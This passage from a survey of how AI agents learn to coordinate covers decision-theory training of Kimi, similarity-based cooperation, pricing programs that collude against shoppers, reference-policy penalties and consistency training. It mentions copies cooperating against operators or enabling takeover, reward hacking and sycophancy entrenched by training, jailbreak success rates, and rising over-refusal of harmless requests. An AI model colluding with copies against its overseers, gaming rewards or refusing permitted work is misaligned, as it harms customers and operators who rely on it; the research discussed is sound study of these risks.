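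Training also changed what Kimi wrote about decision theory in general. When the experimenters asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, the trained model named the causal theory 3.4 times as often as the original had. They also compared answers from before and after training on 130 benchmark questions, where an answer can agree with the causal theory, the evidential theory, both or neither. On 24 questions, the answer changed from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and on two it changed the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with the evidential theory. Only three of the 24 questions concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, so the change went beyond the kind of game used in training.

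The trained model did not express its new view consistently. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, while the original model never did. Most users of the internet forum LessWrong favour cooperating in this game, yet neither model ever answered yes when asked whether the forum recommends irrational behaviour in it.

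The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a set-up that would produce it with little effort, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on games so similar to this one. In more general training with several agents, the pressure might be much weaker and less regular, though there could also be far more of it. Training aimed at a particular decision theory might easily override the effect. A reader of the note adds that a model's answers about decision theory may reflect what its user seems to want to hear.

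Several leading models currently express the opposite view. The note reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its own decision procedure, which generally favours cooperating with copies.

Models' answers to Newcomb's problem provide similar evidence. In this problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found that all seven models it tested in early 2026 favoured taking only the closed box.

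One of the benchmark's developers takes such answers as evidence that AI companies are not yet doing much of the multi-agent training that would push models towards the causal theory. Companies may also already reward teams of agents for their joint result. The answers don't establish how the models would act with real rewards at stake.

### Cooperating only with similar policies

Two systems that aren't copies may still be able to cooperate if they can see how alike they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study games in which two designers each submit a policy. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, usually with some random error.

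In the main example, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both policies always cooperate. If one designer lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap becomes 0.1 and both policies receive numbers between 0.1 and 1.1. The changed policy then defects 20% of the time and the other defects 10% of the time. Each time a policy defects, it gains 1 point and the other player loses 3, so the designer who made the change gains 0.2 points and loses 0.3, a net loss of 0.1. Neither designer can gain by changing only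 their own threshold, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

This argument does not need evidential reasoning, because a designer who changes a policy also changes the number that the other policy receives, which causes the other side to cooperate less. The stakes have to be high enough, though. At the fair, slashing gains a stall 1 point and takes 2 from the other stall, so the same change of threshold would gain 0.2 points and lose 0.2, and the designer would be indifferent to it.

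The designers also have to agree on a threshold. Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives an equilibrium, but two different thresholds in that range do not. Two policies that always defect are also in equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure against the most damaging opponent is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. This holds even if the measure gives only a yes or no. Full access to each other's code would not make any other outcomes equilibria.

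The range includes outcomes that favor one player. A second theorem covers symmetric games where each player's action adds separately to both payoffs. In these games, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, provided the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little about very different policies.

To test whether neural networks can learn such policies, Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complex version of the game, in which each player scored −1 under full cooperation and −5 under full defection. Two networks took turns learning to respond as well as possible to each other. In 26 runs from random starting weights, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar policies improves a network's score if its partner does the same, but neither network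 would have gained by doing so first.

The researchers then gave each network preliminary training that rewarded it for doing well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. After this, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all the runs was −2.77. Preliminary training had produced almost full cooperation, but the networks soon lost some of it as they trained against each other. Training against random networks may also make a policy too willing to cooperate with a trained opponent that is only somewhat similar. The researchers calculated the measure of difference directly from the networks, but systems from rival firms would need a measure that neither firm could fake.

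### Pricing algorithms that become linked

Learning algorithms can also start to coordinate without any information about each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza analyse programs that each learn only from their own payoffs. Each program keeps an estimate of what each action earns, much as the two robots did when they learned which door to use. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, occasionally tries one at random, and updates only the estimate for the action it took.

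With the payoffs from the fair, two such programs can go through a cycle:

1. Both hold for a while, so each program's estimate for holding approaches 1.
2. One program tries slashing a few times and earns 2. Its estimate for slashing overtakes its estimate for holding, and it begins to slash regularly.
3. The other program now loses by holding and soon slashes as well, so both earn 0.
4. Each program's estimate for slashing falls. Its estimate for holding barely changes, because it seldom holds and so seldom updates it.
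5. The estimate for slashing drops below the estimate for holding, and both programs return to holding at about the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each program's payoff depends on what both do. In effect, each program compares the payoff when both hold with the payoff when both slash. The programs do this because one of their estimates is out of date, whereas a superrational player would do it on purpose.

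The error disappears if each program also learns, after every round, what the other price would have earned. While both are slashing, each learns that holding would have earned −1. Its estimate for holding falls below its estimate for slashing, so its estimates no longer lead it back to the higher price. Banchio and Mantegazza show that programs that update all their estimates at the same speed learn to avoid any action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. They also work out the minimum feedback an auction must give to have this effect.

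Kimi's group scoring similarly compared cooperating and defecting against nearly the same partners, so a change in their behaviour could not look like an advantage of cooperating.

### Learners that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how agents learn so that they can take their similarity to each other into account. Reward training usually treats an agent's policy as separate from the world it acts in. The paper's agents instead predict their own actions along with their other observations, using hypotheses about a whole world that includes them.

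At the fair, such an agent might hypothesize either that both stalls run a program that holds or that both run one that slashes. If it supposes that it will hold, it assigns more probability to the first hypothesis, and therefore to the other stall holding. The agent thus reasons evidentially and can choose to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues sum up the principle as "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations", which is close to the claim that coordination requires consistency.

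The agents have a general reason to expect such similarity. They initially give more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions, and a world where two stalls run the same program has a shorter description than one where they run unrelated programs.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its own beliefs. The proof assumes that each agent's initial hypotheses include the true world. To meet this condition in general, they describe an ideal agent that considers every world a computer could simulate. This agent is a theoretical standard that no one could actually run. LLM agents resemble these agents in one way, since the underlying models can predict both observations and actions. But reward training normally uses that ability only as a starting point for the policy.

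### When the correlation is only a belief

Both evidential reasoning and self-prediction rely on beliefs about what the other system would do if this one acted differently. Experience tests only some of those beliefs. Suppose A and B come from different developers and can read each other's code, but neither can work out exactly what the other will do. A considers promising to hold if B holds. A concludes from B's code that B would take advantage of the promise, so A doesn't make it. B expects it would have kept its side. Because A never makes the promise, neither learns who was right, and the same thing can happen each time they meet.

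Both systems might predict actual outcomes very accurately and still disagree about what would have happened if they had acted differently. They could settle some of these disagreements by occasionally cooperating at random, but random actions can also disrupt existing cooperation.

The earlier calculation shows that the right choice can depend on a model's starting beliefs. A model that considers every value of *p* equally likely should slash on evidential grounds, while one that thinks *p* is almost certainly close to 0 or 1 should hold. Exact copies with the same prompt at least start with the same beliefs, but systems from different developers may not, and can then fail to cooperate even if both accept evidential decision theory.

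### Who pays for the cooperation

Shoppers at the fair pay more when the stalls cooperate. The pricing programs also gain from cooperating at their customers' expense, without messages, threats or any intention to collude. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the same mechanism can divide a market. In a model of online advertising auctions, each program learns to bid only on the keywords most valuable to it and leaves the others to its rival. Competition authorities would find no agreement or scheme of punishments.

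Copies could also cooperate against the people who run them. The Kimi note suggests that following causal decision theory might make some ways of taking control harder for models with harmful goals, presumably because those plans depend on copies acting together without communicating. But it also says that agents that follow the theory may be more likely to fight "turf wars" with one another, which could weaken a company's internal security.

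The better kind of credit therefore depends on who else the game affects. A firm might want copies of its model to cooperate when they share a delivery job and to compete when they set prices for rival shops. A single policy can do both only if it tells the two situations apart. Copies that get slightly different inputs in a borderline case may then treat it differently.

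## Training for reward and consistency together

Training on reward alone leaves to chance which of several equally good conventions a system learns and whether it treats slightly different inputs alike. Developers can leave less to chance by also penalising the system for departing from a shared policy or changing its actions abruptly, training it to give the same answer to reworded requests, or giving it written rules about coordination. But all of these methods can make the system ignore differences it should respond to.

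### Staying close to a shared policy

A reference policy is a shared starting policy from which training penalises departures. Training on human feedback typically includes such a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors. Training therefore maximises

average reward − *b* × KL(π ‖ ρ)

where π is the new policy, ρ is the reference and *b* is the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

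KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*))

The sum is over all actions *a*, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. Suppose the reference sends a robot north 90% of the time and south 10%. A policy that always goes north has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. A policy that always goes south has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30, so the less common convention carries a much larger penalty.

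The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to

ρ(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/*b*)

where *r*(*a*) is the action's reward. To see why, call this policy π\*, and let *Z* be the number we divide by to make its probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals *b* log *Z* − *b* KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*.

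Suppose the two doors are equally good, but two training runs estimate their rewards with small errors. The estimated reward for north, relative to south, is 0.1 too high in the first run and 0.1 too low in the second. The reference odds of 9 to 1 become 9 × exp(0.1/*b*) in the first run and 9 × exp(−0.1/*b*) in the second.

| Weight *b* | First run goes north | Second run goes north | They meet, choosing independently |
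|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 89% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 77% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.04% | almost never |

With a weight of 1, both runs keep the common convention about 90% of the time. With a weight of 0.01, they settle on opposite doors because of an error unrelated to the doors. South becomes the more likely choice in the second run when the weight *b* falls below 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. Above that weight, the robots always meet if each takes its most likely action.

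The calculation treats the reward for each door as fixed. If two robots learn together and the partner goes north with probability *p*, then going north earns *p* and going south earns 1 − *p*. A shared policy is stable only if

*p*/(1 − *p*) = 9 exp((2*p* − 1)/*b*)

For small values of *b*, this equation has one stable solution near each door, so chance events early in training can still lead a pair to the south door. When *b* is above about 0.18, only the solution near the north door remains, so the outcome no longer depends on those events.

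However, the penalty suppresses real advantages just as it does errors. If the south door is better, it becomes the more likely choice only when its advantage exceeds *b* log 9, or about 2.2 when *b* is 1. That is more than twice the reward for meeting. The penalty also helps only systems that share a reference. If one developer's reference favours north and another's favours south, a strong penalty preserves the mismatch.

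When the partner is a person, human behaviour is the natural reference. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied this idea to Hanabi by keeping imitation, search and reward training close to a policy learned from human games. In two large experiments with human players, the resulting agent did better than one trained only to respond as well as possible to an imitation of people. However, the method needs many human games. The human experts also did surprisingly poorly with a varied group of unfamiliar partners, so even a good imitation of people doesn't guarantee success with strangers.

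A later study of the same kind, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), shows that a weak penalty can fail. With weights of 0 and 0.01, the agents drifted much further from the human-like policy than with any larger weight, and kept drifting as training went on. With the larger weights, the divergence rose briefly and then fell. The right weight depends on the size of the rewards, so 0.01 in this study isn't directly comparable with 0.01 in the table.

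*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also applies the penalty to simulated driving. Agents train in self-play for 20 billion steps while the penalty pulls them towards a reference policy, ρ, that imitates human drivers. The penalty uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(ρ ‖ π), which becomes infinite if the new policy, π, never takes an action that the reference sometimes takes. An agent can therefore favour one human habit but can't drop the others entirely.

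Driving may involve fewer arbitrary conventions than Hanabi does. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained agents with five random seeds and moved them between simulations of Boston and Singapore. Agents from different seeds succeeded about as often when driving together as agents from the same seed. Perhaps agents can coordinate mostly by using lanes and other vehicles' positions, where in a card game they would use a private code, but comparing seeds doesn't show the cause.

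A developer without records of human behaviour can take the reference from a language model. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a person writes an instruction and an LLM estimates how likely each action is under it. One version of the method then chooses the action with the highest value of

*Q* + λ log *p*

where *Q* is the action's estimated future reward, *p* is the LLM's probability for it and λ is the weight of the instruction. If the LLM gives the north door a probability of 0.9, north gets an advantage of 2.2λ, just as it did with the reference odds of 9 to 1. Two developers could thus share a reference by sharing a sentence, provided that their LLMs interpret it similarly.

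### Penalising abrupt changes

A reference policy helps determine which convention a system learns, but it may itself act differently on nearly identical observations. A smoothness penalty addresses this directly. During training, a program searches for the small disturbance to an observation that would change the policy's action probabilities most, and subtracts a penalty for that change from the reward. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) writes the penalty as

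average over situations *s* of the largest KL(π(*s*), π(*ŝ*))

where *ŝ* is a disturbed version of *s*.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) applies the idea to several agents learning together. It argues that if an environment changes gradually from one situation to the next, some policy that also changes gradually is close to optimal. Searching only among such policies then makes learning easier and the agents less sensitive to noisy observations. In a coordination game, however, the environment includes the partner. If the partner switches doors at a score of 50, the reward for going north also changes abruptly there.

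Smoothness can make coordination worse. The robots whose congestion readings differ by half a point on average miss each other on 0.5% of trips when both switch doors sharply at 50. A smoothness penalty might replace this switch with a probability of going south that rises evenly from 0 at one end of the scale to 1 at the other. If the robots then choose independently, they miss each other on about 33% of trips, because near the middle of the scale each picks a door nearly at random.

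Sharing random numbers brings the rate back to 0.5%, and so does having each robot take its most likely action. The penalty is then useful for removing unnecessary switch points. If a policy alternated between doors at every score, smoothing would remove nearly all the switch points before the robots took their most likely actions.

The mathematical guarantees are weak for long tasks. The 2023 study of observation disturbances proves a limit on how much reward a policy can lose, based on how much its action probabilities change. The limit includes the factor

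√2 × [1 + γ ÷ (1 − γ)²] × the largest reward in one step

where γ is the discount, the rate at which later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, this factor is about 14,000, although the total reward can't exceed 100. The guarantee therefore means little unless the probabilities hardly change at all. The study also warns that penalties of this kind can restrict what a policy is able to express and so lower its performance. It instead builds a limit on abrupt changes into the network.

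Both studies treat observations as similar when they are numerically close, which doesn't suit text. A developer can instead collect several wordings of one task and penalise differences between the answers. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this for models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task described in words. Such a model may score the same movements differently when the description is reworded, so two robots could learn different habits just because their developers described the task differently. Training minimised the usual prediction error plus the variance of the scores across wordings. This made Qwen3-VL-4B's scores more consistent and more accurate for all three ways of rewriting the descriptions. Consistency had no evident downside here, probably because training also gave the model the correct scores.

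### Giving the same answer to reworded requests

Consistency training rewards a language model for acting the same way on different versions of a request. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two forms of it at Google DeepMind. They wanted to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy) and from answering harmful requests disguised as fiction or role play.

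Both forms start with a clean prompt and a version that contains an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A". In bias-augmented consistency training, the model learns to give the version with the cue the same answer it gave the clean prompt. In activation consistency training, the model learns to process the shared part of the two prompts the same way internally. Neither form needs a person to write the right answer.

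For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first form cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused more requests that only looked harmful. Averaged over two tests of each kind, the results were:

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| On answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| On internal processing | 38.1% | 88.3% |

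The harmless requests were chosen to look suspicious, so the loss on ordinary requests is probably smaller. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would reduce the loss. They also warn that models might learn to ignore too much information, and that a model that behaves badly on clean prompts would learn to do so more consistently.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested that second danger on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. They compared seven methods that make a model agree with itself. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. Sycophancy fell less often, in 12% to 42% of runs depending on the method. They suggest that consistency training tends to suppress bad behaviour when it is unstable and reinforce it when it is stable.

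The same mechanism could affect conventions. Suppose one developer's model goes north 60% of the time and another's goes north 40% of the time, and each goes south otherwise. If each learns to repeat its own most common choice, the first always goes north and the second always goes south. Two copies of the same model then always meet, up from 52% of the time, but a mixed pair never meets, down from 48%.

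No published study appears to test whether consistency training improves coordination. The studies here examine one model at a time. *RoParQ* (2025), for example, teaches models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stays the same. Such training would probably help copies that receive differently worded orders, because the wording would change their choice of door less often. An experiment could give two copies different wordings of the same order and compare how often they meet before and after training.

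### Agreeing on written rules

Independent developers may be unable to share a reference policy or training data, but they can publish and adopt the same text. Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of principles that each developer gives to its agents. The principles have to be general because the developers don't know in advance which situations their agents will face together.

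The researchers wrote one definition by hand. It rules out an action that depends on a signalling convention when a different convention would work equally well. It also rules out a division of roles that symmetrical players could just as well reverse. They then had a program search for a better definition:

1. The program starts with five definitions written by an LLM.
2. It picks one of the best so far and asks GPT-5.4 to change it, for example by adding or rewording a point.
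3. A critic, also an LLM, revises ten game-playing programs to follow the new definition. If these don't coordinate better with one another than programs revised under the old definition, the new one is dropped.
4. Otherwise the program tests the new definition with fifteen game-playing programs in each of two games. It keeps the definition unless another does at least as well in both games and better in one.

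After twenty rounds, the search produced a definition about a third as long as the handwritten one. Under this definition, agents should prefer actions that make sense if a partner interprets them in any of several ways, and avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

With the handwritten definition, LLMs that chose each action themselves solved the Cat and Dog game. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored the safe 5 points in every game across all sixteen pairings, compared with an average of 3.3 without the definition. Alice can gain from the definition even if Bob's developer hasn't adopted it, because any sensible Bob can name an animal he sees.

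Results were mixed when five LLMs wrote complete programs. The table gives average scores for programs by different models.

| Game | Without the definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Changing places in a tunnel | −21.8 | −16.0 |
| Two equally good codes, with a safe option worth 8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |

Results in the second and third games varied too much between programs for the improvements to be reliable. The gain in Cat and Dog and the loss in the last game are both clear. In that last game, most programs had shared an alphabetical code worth 10 points. The definition discouraged this arbitrary but successful convention, and the average result fell below even that of the safe option.

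The definition can also stop agents from developing a code when they have time to do so. In the ten-round game, two players can score 50 by always taking the safe option. If they instead try a signal in the first round, even a wrong guess, which loses 10 points, shows them the code, and nine correct guesses then bring the total to 80. Without the definition, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both pairs scored exactly 50. The definition eliminated their failures, which had occurred in 4% and 16% of games, but greatly lowered their average scores.

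For Grok 4.1 Fast, the definition found by the search did better than the handwritten one. This held even when Grok chose each action itself, although the search had used only complete programs. The search's definition also brought modest gains when programs by different models played together. Neither definition improved scores in a small version of Hanabi. All these tests put the definition in the prompt or gave it to a critic. Hayler and colleagues suggest training models to comply with such a definition, but leave this to future work.

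They compare their definitions to the constitutions that some AI developers write to set standards for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, acknowledges that clear rules make behaviour more predictable. But it generally favours good judgement, because rules can fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, and it reserves absolute rules for a few high-stakes cases.

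The case for rules is stronger when agents must coordinate, because two agents can each judge soundly and still choose differently. A rule such as "the player named first crosses first" would settle who goes first, but the handwritten definition contains no such rule. Each agent has to judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential, and agents from different developers may judge differently.

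### Ignoring a difference that matters

*Position* (2026) argues for training LLMs to be more self-consistent and lists differences between prompts that a model should usually ignore, including wording, length, misleading cues and irrelevant facts about the user. But it notes that much of a model's usefulness comes from inferring facts about the user and responding to them. Whether a difference is irrelevant therefore depends on the request, and a developer who wrongly treats a difference as irrelevant trains the model to ignore information it needs.

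Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured this problem in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied four forms of consistency training to two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. Ideally, a model would learn to resist wrong suggestions while still accepting correct ones.

None of the four methods achieved this. On questions the models had answered wrongly on their own, they initially followed both correct and wrong suggestions more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about the same for each. In the training data, 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were correct, so ignoring all of them was a reasonable policy. Ignoring every suggestion also fully satisfies the training objective, because the model then gives the same answer with or without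 one.

Gupta and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the target answers to reflect whether the suggestion was right. They modified one method this way, which mostly weakened the whole effect, and the model still didn't learn to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

For two robots, the suggestion might be an operator's note naming the best door for the day. A note that both robots reliably see works like the public sign in the corridor. If training teaches both robots to ignore the notes, they can still meet at their usual door, but that door may be slower. If only one robot ignores the notes, and the notes name each door equally often, the robots meet half the time.

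The training can also create a new inconsistency. Gupta and colleagues placed every training suggestion before the question, and the effect was usually much weaker for suggestions after the answer options. In one comparison of similarly persuasive cues, activation consistency training removed 82% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong suggestions placed before the options, but only 17% for those placed after. Two copies could therefore respond differently to the same note because it came first in one prompt and last in the other. Another method also worked on suggestions at the end of the prompt when its training data placed them in several positions, but for Llama this halved the effect on suggestions at the start.

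A model can also look consistent for the wrong reason. After one form of training, Gemma chose answer D on 54% of questions that contained no suggestion. A model that favours D will resist any suggestion to choose A, B or C, even if it has not learned to ignore suggestions. Likewise, a robot that always goes north would pass every consistency test, even if the north door were locked.

A good test therefore includes differences that should change the action. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes such a test for robots that follow written instructions. The researchers trained a robot policy on reworded instructions paired with correct actions. They then gave it the wrong instruction for a task, to check that it hadn't learned to recognise the scene and ignore the words. It completed the original task in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 2.4% without the extra training,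 so it was still following its instructions.

Rewarding correct actions can help a model keep the differences that matter. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wang and colleagues trained models on suggestions that were correct half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The models continued to do well when the suggestion was right.

When a developer combines such a reward with a penalty for inconsistency, the penalty also has to be the right size. Suppose the two robots earn 10% more at the south door over a run of neighbouring congestion scores. Each robot's reward depends only on its own door, and training subtracts a penalty whenever the two readings lead to different doors. With a penalty of 1, equal to the actual loss from a missed meeting at the north door, the robots choose the south door for runs of at least 11 scores, the best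 minimum length found in the earlier calculation. With a penalty of 0.2, they choose it for runs as short as 3 scores, and with a penalty of 5, they ignore any run shorter than 51.

The developer can avoid guessing how large the penalty for inconsistency should be by training each policy with a copy that receives a slightly different observation, and rewarding the pair only when they meet. For LLM agents, the copies could receive different wordings of the same order. Each inconsistency then lowers the reward by as much as it would lower performance in use, and the policy can still respond to differences when doing so is worth the risk of failing to meet. However, chance still determines which of several equally good doors a policy learns to choose, so separately trained systems would also need a shared reference policy or a written rule to settle on the same one.
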